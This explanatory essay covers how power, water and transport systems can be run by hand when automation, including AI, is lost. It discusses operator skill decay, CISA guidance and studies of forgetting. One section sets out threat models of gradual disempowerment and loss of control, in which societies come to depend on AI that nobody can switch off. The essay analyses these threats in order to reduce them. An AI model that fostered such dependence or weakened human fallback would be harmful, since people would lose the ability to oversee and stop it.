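# Running power, water, food and transport by hand: manual fallback and human skill in automated infrastructure

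## How automated infrastructure is run, and what running it by hand requires

Machines do most of the moment-to-moment work of running power grids, waterworks, railways, aircraft and the food supply. Controllers open valves, trip breakers and hold altitudes, while a fairly small staff watches, plans and repairs. Engineers call the computers and devices that sense and control physical equipment operational technology, to distinguish them from office computers. Manual fallback means running such a system by human decision and hand-operated equipment after its operators have lost the automation, stopped trusting it or switched it off. Degraded modes fall between normal running and full manual fallback. They are planned ways of running with part of the automation missing, usually more slowly and with less capacity.

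Most of this machinery is conventional automation: relays, controllers and autopilots that follow fixed rules. Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, are newer. A town could lose them and hardly notice, but losing the conventional automation would be more serious, for reasons that are easiest to see in an ordinary waterworks.

### The layers of a waterworks

In a plant that turns river water into drinking water, pumps lift the water out of the river. A dosing pump adds coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together. The clumps settle in a basin, beds of sand filter out most of what remains, and chlorine kills germs that get past the sand. The treated water goes into a storage tank and then to the town, often through pumping stations and water towers some miles away.

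The lowest layer is plain hardware, such as a valve with a handwheel or a pump with a start button on its own panel. Above it are sensors and motors. A probe measures the level in the tank, a meter at the filter outlet measures turbidity (cloudiness, the usual sign of whether a filter is working), and an electric motor turns the valve. Next come the local controllers. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small rugged computer that reads the sensors many times a second and applies rules such as "if the tank falls below this level, start the second pump". Above the PLCs is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system a control room uses to monitor and command distant equipment and receive alarms from it. Next is planning software, which holds past readings and maintenance schedules, and above that is the company's office network.

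AI tools can enter at several of these layers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts them by level. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and it wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They use the Purdue Model, a common scheme that numbers the levels from 0 for field devices to 5 for business networks. Applied to the waterworks, their list looks like this:

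| Level | At the waterworks | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level probes, turbidity meters, valve motors | Source of readings for training predictive models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs at pumps and filters | In some modern controllers, small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or help to hold a known safe state |
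| 2: local supervision | SCADA screens and alarms | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of readings, maintenance planning | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, reporting, company planning | Language models and AI agents for office work; joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

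The agencies' list includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it doesn't show how many plants have installed these systems. In most of the listed uses, AI advises. The agencies are warier of AI that acts directly on the controls, because a problem there can escalate before an operator notices it. They place language models at the business levels, where the models might work on data exported from the plant, and write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their definition of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic, the notation in which engineers write the fixed rules of many PLCs, but the guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents.

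CISA and its partners list "AI Dependency" as a risk. They warn that people who rely too much on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and that operators may lose the skills to run equipment safely "manually or without the AI functionality". They recommend training staff to check an AI tool's output against something else, such as their own senses, a vibration or temperature sensor or a voltage reading, and giving them clear written procedures for when the output is wrong. The agencies cite no study of operators to support the warning, so it counts as expert opinion. The quoted phrase also covers two situations, running equipment by hand and running it without AI, which demand very different things of people.

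### From AI to fixed rules, and from fixed rules to hands

Suppose the waterworks has a model that recommends a coagulant dose every few minutes from the river's turbidity, temperature and flow, and the operators switch it off. The PLC still runs the dosing pump, but a person now has to choose the dose and enter the rate. The readings, alarms and scheduled filter washing continue as before. The old way to choose a dose is the jar test, in which an operator stirs samples of river water with different doses in a row of beakers and sees which clears best. Washington State's *Core Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for Water Treatment Plants* includes jar testing, and the State of Oregon's *Standard Operating Procedures Needed At Surface Water Treatment Plants* includes dose changes in its short list. Even this easy step down from automation requires an old skill, though only from one person,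 who has a little time to think.

CISA and its partners ask for mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to "traditional automation or manual", for thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant defaults to non-AI control, and for contracts that let the operator disable AI features in a vendor's product. Returning to non-AI control can still be difficult or impossible. Some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A utility that scraps its older control scheme when it buys a newer one has nothing to return to. If an AI tool has been rewriting the control logic, the rules are no longer the ones the staff knew, and the plant needs a saved copy of the last good version.

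If the PLCs and SCADA are also lost, washing a filter takes many manual steps. Washing forces clean water backwards through the sand to lift out the dirt. An operator shuts the inlet, lets the water level fall, opens the drain, and opens the wash valve slowly enough not to carry off the sand. When the water runs clear, the operator reverses the sequence and sends the first filtered water to waste until its turbidity falls. Meanwhile, staff have to adjust the coagulant and chlorine doses whenever the flow changes and keep track of the tower across town as it fills or empties. The controllers did all of this at once, but people have to do it one task at a time and on foot.

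Operators running a water plant by hand also lose its automatic shutdown. The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board (2012) is a body of state and provincial health and environmental managers whose design standards many US states use. Under its standards, a surface water plant that runs with nobody on site must shut itself down on every major alarm and may not restart itself afterwards. The control system performs that shutdown, so once the control system is off, a person has to notice the bad water and stop the plant.

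In the same policy, the Board requires that the plant's control system allow manual operation of all equipment, but the word "manual" can mislead. An operator who sets a pump to "manual" on a SCADA screen overrides an automatic rule, which is useful when the rule is at fault, but the command still travels through the network and the PLC. If either has failed or can't be trusted, only a switch or wheel on the machine itself will work. A utility can therefore truthfully report that its plant has manual control even if its staff can't run the plant without computers.

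### What manual running needs

Full manual running needs five things: equipment that people can work by hand, readings, communications, enough people, and practised people.

Running a plant by hand first requires equipment that can be operated by hand. If a valve has no handwheel and a pump has no switch of its own, staff who know exactly what the plant needs still have to wait for a technician. A waterworks run by hand still needs chemicals for treatment and electricity for its pumps, from the grid or from a generator with fuel. After a total blackout, the grid itself has to restart from nothing, a procedure that engineers call black start. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, published advice called *CI Fortify* (2026) with foreign partners. *CI Fortify* says that operators in a crisis are likely to compete with one another for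 fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders.

Without readings, a crew with working valves can move water but can't tell whether it is safe to drink. By the time of the Board's 2012 edition, treatment goals for filtered water had fallen below 0.1 NTU, the unit of turbidity, and water looks clear to the eye at many times that level. The crew therefore needs gauges on the pipes, a bench or hand-held turbidity meter and a chlorine test kit, all of which must work without the control network. Without them, the town will probably be told to boil its water. False readings are worse than missing ones, because operators who see normal values on a screen have no reason to go and check. *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (Mondaq, 2026) describes attacks on PLCs in which intruders altered the displayed data and disabled alarm logic.

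Running a water system by hand takes communication, because the person at the pump cannot see the tower. Someone at the tower has to radio when to stop pumping, or a crew has to drive back and forth to keep the tower from overflowing or running dry. Ordinary telephones may not work, and TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA advises operators to prepare to run without reliable telecommunications, internet access, vendors or service providers. The Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to set up emergency communication for their staff beforehand, record emergency contacts for every outside organisation their systems connect to, and keep the isolation plan on paper.

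The number of people a plant needs depends on how much of its work is automated. Under the Board's policy, an unattended plant may run with one certified operator on standby within reasonable reach and one on-site check a day. Run by hand, the same plant needs somebody there at every hour. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working forty hours each, without allowing for illness, and a sizable plant has more than one post to fill. WaterISAC's *Peer Use Case* (2020) reports that John D'Aoust, manager of the plant at Haverhill, Massachusetts, said during the pandemic that his staff of ten was prepared to operate with a single person on site. That was a sensible response to a shortage of people, but it depended entirely on the automation.

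A short-handed crew at a water plant can cut output, run fewer filters and draw on stored water for a while. The Board requires plants to store enough finished water to meet demand and give the disinfectant its contact time when automation fails or the plant shuts down. Stored water lasts hours or days. After that, a plant usually borrows staff from the next town, but in a correlated failure, when many sites lose automation at once, none has staff to lend.

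Practised staff are the hardest requirement to check from outside. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), from the mutual-aid network of Florida's water utilities, gives the most practical advice on this. It recommends that the chief operator write a procedure for each critical part of the plant, with photographs and labels, simple enough for a new hire to follow alone on shift. Copies should be kept beside the equipment as well as in the control room. The plant also needs one complete procedure for switching the whole system from SCADA to manual. Managers should then drill the staff and test their competence, if necessary as part of the yearly evaluation.

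Written procedures are for stand-ins as much as for the regular crew. *Planning for Success and Security*, from RCAP, an American body that assists rural utilities, describes an emergency that the writer thinks an operations manual within reach would have prevented. A manual can give the order in which to turn the valves, but it takes practice to judge whether the water in a beaker is clear enough, or what to do first when the river turns brown overnight. A crew without that practice works slowly, makes dosing mistakes and may hurt itself with the chemicals. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, which is US federal guidance, advises operators to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually" and to test backups and standby systems routinely. None of this advice comes with evidence of how much practice is enough.

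### Three ways to lose the automation

How many of the five a plant still has on the day depends a good deal on why the automation went.

Sometimes the control system breaks because a controller fails, water gets into a cabinet, or an update is faulty. The failure comes without warning, which makes it hard to staff for, but it usually stays at one site, the instruments that still work give correct readings, and the vendor and neighbours can help. The Board's rules suit this case well. They require weekly checks of the communication and control systems, a backup battery for the controls, and stored water.

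An attack takes away more, because the intruder chooses the moment, can lock operators out by changing passwords and network addresses, and can strike many places at once, as happened to more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in July 2026. Most of those systems kept running by manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Staff cannot trust what is left of the system until someone has checked or rebuilt it, so they may have to work manually for a long time. CISA, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, advises planning for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months" and practising the switch to manual control in case isolation also fails.

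Third, the owners may switch the automation off themselves because they no longer trust it or fear an intrusion through it. Unlike the victims of a breakdown or an attack, they can choose the hour, fill the tanks and call in extra staff, and their machinery is intact. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing this in stages, and illustrates them with a fictional electricity transmission company. The company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts every link between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other control systems, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. Managers should decide in advance what will trigger each step.

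Isolation in this sense is a degraded mode, well short of full manual fallback. The PLCs and SCADA keep working inside the boundary, and people mainly have to handle the traffic that used to cross it, such as data exchanged with neighbouring utilities. However, an AI tool that runs in a vendor's cloud stops working when the outside links are cut, so isolation can force a utility back to conventional automation even if it had no problem with its AI. If the controllers themselves may be compromised, for example because an intruder has got into the same model elsewhere, disconnecting them from outside networks isn't enough and staff have to run the equipment by hand.

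A warning serious enough to make one utility switch off systems by choice will have reached the others too. They may all do so in the same week and need the same contractors and chemical deliveries. Prudent decisions by individual owners could together lead to a correlated failure that no breakdown would have caused. A utility can at least find out beforehand what its own systems depend on. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodic tests in which the operator isolates all its vital systems, because testing only one or a few may leave some dependencies undiscovered.

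## Why automation is expected to erode the skills it relies on

The reasoning behind CISA's warning about lost skills is more than forty years old. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about the people running industrial processes, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She had conventional controllers and autopilots in mind.

### What automation leaves for people to do

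She argues that a control system designer who regards operators as slow and unreliable will automate every task he can specify, leaving the operators with whatever he could not work out how to automate. They usually end up watching the machinery and taking over when it goes wrong.

Operators need physical skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another, as someone at a waterworks does when raising the flow through a filter. Experienced operators make the change smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make the process swing above and below the target. She holds that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of when and how far to adjust. An operator with twenty years' experience, the last ten spent watching a screen, may therefore handle a valve like a beginner. He will also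 struggle to tell whether a swinging gauge means a fault in the plant or a mistake of his own. His task is also harder than the ones he used to practise, because he takes over only when something has already gone wrong.

She argued that the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fades for similar reasons. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skill of staff who had once run them by hand, and she saw no reason to expect later generations to have the same skill. Her argument therefore covers both skill decay in a person who stops practising and the deskilling of a workforce whose newcomers never learn.

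People are bad at monitoring automated machinery. Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, showed that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owner installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

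Bainbridge proposed that operators should run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers find that laughable, she wrote, they must provide simulators instead. A primitive simulator will teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Training should also teach general ways of solving problems, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Written procedures can't cover every event either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

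The paper reasons from other people's studies, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. Automation that seldom fails clearly deprives operators of practice, though she notes that a plant with frequent alarms gives them plenty. She offers no figures for how fast skills fade, which matter because a skill that returns after an hour's refresher is no great loss. Psychologists have since measured rates of forgetting in the laboratory. She also assumes that people will have to take over from the automation. They need not do so if a process can stop cheaply and safely, and there she recommends automatic shutdown, but they must for an aircraft in flight or a town's water supply, where stopping would itself cause harm.

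### Slow to notice and slow to diagnose

Control engineers describe control as a loop of reading a gauge, moving a valve, and reading the gauge again to see the effect. A person who supervises an automatic controller sees the same gauge but is outside the loop because the controller moves the valve. Such a person tends to notice trouble late and then needs time to work out what it is, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

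Bainbridge explained the delay by what operators hold in memory. Someone running a process by hand remembers few raw readings, but remembers the predictions and decisions drawn from them, for example that a tank will be full by four o'clock. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture. Anyone who has to take over from a machine at once has not had time to build it. An automatic controller can also hide a fault. If a pipe begins to leak, the controller speeds up the pump to hold the pressure, and the pressure reading stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

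The experiments she cites don't all favour keeping people in the loop. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Supervising seems to reduce people's awareness while freeing some of their attention, and which effect matters more depends partly on how busy they are.

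*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to identify where the ironies persisted thirty years after the argument was first presented. Case studies can show that a problem still occurs, but not how often.

An AI tool that only advises may still erode skill, even though a person enters the dose or sets the flow. Bainbridge thought that people following computer advice would react more slowly than people who worked out the steps themselves, and would get no practice in thinking. She also wrote that an operator can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by a method, and at a pace, that the operator can follow. Many machine-learning models do not meet that condition.

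Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, adds that people who feel they have no control over an outcome also feel less responsible for it. In an early draft he contrasted older automation, which sounds an alarm when it fails, with generative AI, which gives no clear sign. He dropped the contrast because the history of industrial disasters is less clear-cut, and older systems have also failed silently.

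### From lost skill to machines that nobody can switch off

Writers on AI risk extend the argument from one control room to a whole society. An early version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people in a seventeen-year bombing campaign. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

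Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. People gradually let machines make more decisions because the results are better, without handing over power in a single act or having it seized. Society also grows more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy himself worried mainly about robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves.

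The computer scientist Stuart Russell later called a similar danger enfeeblement. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) summarises it as the gradual loss of the know-how people need to maintain their own civilisation. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each decision to rely on AI makes independent action slightly harder, until going back may become practically impossible.

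Kaczynski describes people who can't do without machines, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy, culture and state that stop needing people. The paper argues that these systems have served human interests tolerably well partly because they relied on human work, taxes and cooperation. When AI supplies those more cheaply, people lose influence over all three systems, and losses in one spread to the others. The paper cites neither Joy nor Kaczynski, so the similarity doesn't prove that its argument came from theirs.

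Kulveit and colleagues' most useful idea for infrastructure is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to replace it, even before the machine arrives. A school-leaver who expects water plants to run themselves will train for something else, and a utility with the same expectation will cut its apprenticeships. Bainbridge's mechanism starts after automation, but this one could leave a plant short of skilled operators while it still depends on them. They derive the idea from incentives and offer no measurements.

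When applied to power or water, the argument depends on four premises: people will keep handing decisions to machines, their own ability will fade as they do so, the systems will become too complex to run without the machines, and switching the machines off will then have consequences that no one will accept. Bainbridge's argument supports the second premise, and the other three need to be tested separately.

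**Handing over decisions.** A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI argues that professions learn by trial and error what to delegate. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and the profession learned to check. This works where mistakes come to light quickly. But when a plant's staff forget how to run it by hand, nothing reveals the loss until the automation fails, so they may learn too late that they delegated too much.

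In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broader objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, although people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and film and television writers have struck over AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which would leave people with manual skills in some places. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he foresees a bloc of people who would defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition will displace those who resist. That reply is weaker for a municipal waterworks, which has no local competitor,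 although budget pressure may have the same effect.

Some conventional systems are already too complex to run without automation. Certain failures in a pressurised-water reactor leave only seconds to respond, and Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response is adequate in such cases. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People accept such machines because their rules are fixed and engineers can test them. Owners lose control of a machine when they have reason to distrust its decisions but still can't do without it. Waterworks still use AI mostly for advice, so the idea that they will become too complex to run without it is a forecast for now.

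*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis of AI, lists economic, operational, political and psychological reasons why managers may refuse to take a system offline even when they see that they should. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still be unable to intervene easily, because it has no workable alternative. According to the same paper, independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for changing over reduce this difficulty.

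In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also treats dependence as a matter of degree. He asks how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. In his judgement, societal dependence on AI and public support for it would be "difficult" to reverse, while the release of catastrophically dangerous models would be "almost impossible" to reverse. His proposed restraint would let existing AI systems keep running unless they are catastrophically dangerous, so a government could stop the training of stronger models while utilities kept the tools they had. Kaczynski's dilemma arises only if people need to stop the AI already in use.

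*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human ability collapses once AI capability passes a critical level, then recovers orders of magnitude more slowly than it fell. When AI capability is 0.9, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves 92% more ability than the model's baseline. These results follow from the model's equations, and nobody has observed them. An ability 92% above a very small baseline might still be too little to run anything.

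### The 72-hour test

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, turns the argument into a question an inspector could check: could this institution run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week? The post distinguishes real fallback from fallback that exists only in slide decks and risk registers. An institution with real fallback has set triggers for switching AI off, named the people who may do it and drilled the procedure, and its leaders have watched staff work safely without AI.

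In the paper's example of a chemical plant, console operators could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist team, and might have thirty minutes to show that the unit was stable. The AI would then return only as an adviser, while people kept control and compared its suggestions with their own decisions. The plant would record how long staff took to gain control, their error rate without AI and the share of them who had taken part in a drill. In a hypothetical exercise on a distillation column, the AI dashboard disappears, the alarm list grows noisier, and a junior operator turns out never to have run the column without the AI. The crew expect to stabilise it within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer. According to the paper, sector-wide studies of AI in petrochemicals do not yet exist.

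The test covers only the loss of AI. Operators keep their control system, hard-wired alarms and emergency shutdown, so a plant could pass and still be unable to run on handwheels. Three days is also short compared with the "weeks to months" of isolation CISA wants operators to plan for. A crew can work double shifts for three days but hardly for a month, and a trial at one plant while its neighbours run normally doesn't test a failure that affects several plants at once. Still, a three-day run is better evidence than a written policy that a plant can operate without AI for at least that long.

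### The case for letting the skill go

People have abandoned many skills and are better off for it. Towns don't keep hand-weavers in reserve in case the mills stop, and no telephone company could go back to connecting every call by hand. Losing those skills did little harm because mills and exchanges break down separately, shops hold stock, and a broken machine is usually replaced with another machine. Modern cities also can't do without electricity, and engineers have responded by making the supply more reliable. On this view, dependence on machines is a normal part of modern life, and practicing how to manage without them wastes money and attention.

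Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move on to harder work, while AI may do nearly all cognitive work. This argument is relevant to jobs and political influence, but it does not show that a waterworks needs people who can wash a filter by hand. A better reply is that running a plant by hand is still needed, though rarely, whereas weaving by hand became obsolete. A manual skill is obsolete, rather than rarely needed, if something else can do the job when the automation fails.

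Automation has also coincided with safer work. Airliners crash far less often per flight than in the 1950s, and autopilots took over most of the flying in the meantime. Engines, radar and training improved over the same decades, so automation can't explain the whole gain. Practising by hand on live equipment also carries its own risk. In an invented example, a plant loses its automation once in twenty years, and a practised crew would then spare the town three days of boiling its water. The benefit averages 3.6 hours a year. If mistakes during practice cause more than 3.6 hours of boil-water notices a year, the town is better off without the practice. Simulators avoid that harm, and the benefit of practice grows when many plants fail together, but practice on live equipment can still do more harm than good.

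A second machine may also be a better backup than a person. In a discussion of whether a superintelligent AI would want to keep people as a reserve, a commenter on the forum post *Living with AGI* suggests that sealed, highly redundant systems would be sturdier because human unpredictability and political upheaval couldn't affect them. The same reasoning applies to a pumping station. A standby controller's performance doesn't decline through disuse or boredom, staff can test it every week, and it acts within seconds.

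A backup is more valuable the more independent it is of the system it backs up. Suppose a controller is out of action one day in a thousand. If two controllers fail for unrelated reasons, both will be out one day in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a faulty update or an intruder, both will be out about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Fully separate backups cost money, and a person working a handwheel shares fewer causes of failure with a controller than a second, identical controller does.

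A plant that has kept its ordinary controllers can fall back on them when it switches off its AI. If those controllers fail or come under suspicion, a standby of the same make on the same network may well be affected too. The case for people who can work the equipment by hand is therefore much stronger for conventional automation than for AI.

### Observations that would favour each side

Most of the disagreement is about facts that people could observe.

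| Point in dispute | Would favour keeping manual skill | Would favour letting it go |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | Long-time supervisors do much worse than colleagues who regularly run the equipment, and refreshers help little | A short refresher restores the skill, or newcomers manage with written procedures |
| Noticing trouble | Supervisors find faults later than people in control, under a realistic workload | Supervisors find them as soon, because they have attention to spare |
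| Switching off | Owners keep running systems they distrust, or fail 72-hour trials | Owners switch systems off for days at little cost |
| Backup machines | Main and standby systems fail together | Standby systems keep working through real failures and attacks |
| Practice | Crews who practise prevent more harm than their mistakes cause | Practice on live equipment causes more harm than it prevents |

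Accident reports alone would give a biased picture, because investigators write them when a crew loses control of a plant. They have little reason to write one when a standby controller takes over unnoticed or an operator runs the pumps by hand until morning.

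## Laboratory experiments on how fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge gave no rate for the fading she described. Psychologists measure it by teaching people a task, testing them at the end of training, keeping them away from the task for a set time and then testing them again. They usually express the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person scores about as well as the sixteenth-lowest of a hundred people did just after training. Researchers can use this unit to combine results from tasks as different as typing and taking apart a machine gun, but they can't tell from it how many more mistakes people make or how many more minutes they take.

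### What the pooled studies found

Reviews before 1998 summarised these studies only in words. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) gathered 189 results from some fifty studies, set aside 11 extreme ones and combined the rest numerically. The remaining 178 results covered 8,719 people, and 88% of the data came from laboratories. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, repeated the calculation on studies published up to 1998, but only for procedural skills, which a person shows by a physical action such as inserting a breathing tube. It left out tests of reciting steps or ticking answers.

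The table gives the loss in standard deviations, with the number of results behind each figure. Tatel's figures are for tasks scored on accuracy.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: all skills | Tatel: procedural skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89 results, 1 to 7 days) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
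| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The 1998 figures seem to show a larger loss after one week than after two months, which can't be true of any one person. Each row combines different studies of different tasks, and some of the early studies asked people to memorise nonsense syllables. Tatel suggests that such tasks explain much of the large loss in the first week. The two calculations agree on a loss of a little over one standard deviation between six months and a year. Beyond a year, their estimates differ by a factor of two, with one based on three results and the other on seven.

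The 1998 paper's summary gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which means that about 92% of people just after training would have outscored the average participant. The paper's wording, that this participant was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, is easy to misread as a small drop because the 92% makes sense only as a rank.

For a plant that staff have to run by hand, the more useful result is that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks, which involve reading a situation, solving a problem or deciding, than on physical tasks, which need strength or coordination. The average losses were 1.15 and 0.75 standard deviations. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because losses were about three times as large when researchers counted errors as when they timed people, and they counted errors more often in cognitive tasks. Going by the number of results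 of each kind, this could account for roughly a quarter of the difference. Arthur and colleagues also excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the period without practice, which helps cognitive skills most. An operator who thinks through a filter wash from time to time may therefore keep more of the skill than the average suggests.

*The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, 1971) found the same split within a single job. After four months without practice, people trained to fly on instruments could control the aircraft almost as well as before, but they had forgotten much of the procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the mental skills involved: recalling the steps, keeping track of which are done, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising when something is abnormal. Regulators drew on the research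 when they set rules for recent experience. A pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly in visual conditions with no passengers, but needs practice within the past six months to fly on instruments. At a waterworks, turning the wash valve is like controlling the aircraft, and knowing when to turn it is like remembering the procedures.

### A forgetting curve

Tatel also fitted straight lines to 1,276 results from studies of all years, sorted by length of disuse. For each month without regular use, performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations on accuracy and by 0.06 on speed or on scores that mixed the two. Tatel then expressed these losses as shares of what people had gained in training, which was 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy, 1.89 for speed and 2.47 for mixed scores. In the curve below, each full block represents a tenth of that gain.

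| Months of little or no use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (end of training) | ██████████ 100% | ██████████ 100% | ██████████ 100% |
| 3 | ███████ 68% | ████████▌ 83% | ███████ 69% |
| 6 | █████ 52% | ███████ 72% | ██████ 61% |
| 9 | ███▌ 36% | ██████ 62% | █████▌ 54% |
| 12 | ██ 20% | █████ 52% | ████▌ 46% |
| 15 | ▌ 5% | ████ 42% | ████ 39% |
| 18 | nothing left | ███ 32% | ███ 31% |
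| 24 | nothing left | █ 12% | █▌ 16% |

The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that half the gain is lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

The curve is much less reliable for long gaps in practice than for short ones. Of the 493 gaps behind the fitted lines and the scatter around them, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left the two longest, of five and ten years, out of the fit because they would have skewed it. A line that reaches zero after fifteen months also implies that people end up no better than before they were trained, which is hard to believe of skills such as driving or typing. Tatel also tried curved lines, which fitted the accuracy scores better, but rejected them because they showed skill rising again at some point during disuse.

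The slope may understate the loss in some ways and overstate it in others. Many researchers reported only an average over several attempts at the second test, which hides part of the loss because people relearn during those attempts. In 378 of the 1,352 results, people did better after the gap than before it, mostly when the gap was a week or less. However, each month of disuse reduced accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations less on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. Accuracy also faded more slowly in unpublished studies than in published ones. The accuracy column is therefore probably too pessimistic for plant workers.

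The curve also doesn't show how quickly a skill comes back. Experiments from the early twentieth century onwards found that people who had stopped practising needed far fewer attempts to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it. One theory is that the skill stays in memory but newer habits and information block access to it. Tatel contrasts a cyclist, who wobbles at first but soon rides normally, with someone whose first chest compressions on a patient are poor. Work at a water plant includes both kinds of task. A crew that washes a filter clumsily can send the water to waste and try again, but if it gets the chlorine dose wrong, the water may reach the town before anyone notices.

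### Refreshers at a simulated waste-water plant

Occasional practice seems to slow the loss. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap, even if that was only an earlier test. The studies also differed in many other ways, so a direct experiment is better evidence. Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum ran several, using a task close to real control-room work.

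The students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. The basic start-up has 13 steps in a fixed order. The operator sets a valve to a given flow, waits until a tank holds 200 litres, opens the next valve, and later switches on a heater and waits for 60 degrees before starting the next stage. The whole start-up must take no more than three minutes. Every 50 seconds the operator must also read and report the level of another tank. The amount of purified gas at the end shows how well the start-up went.

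*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three studies of 80 engineering students each. One study used the fixed sequence. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature, and in the third, students had to run a second short sequence alongside the main one. All the students trained for two hours in week one and repeated the start-up without help in week three. In week two, a quarter of the students in each study got no refresher. The others spent about half an hour practising the start-up, taking it as a test, or going through it mentally and on paper.

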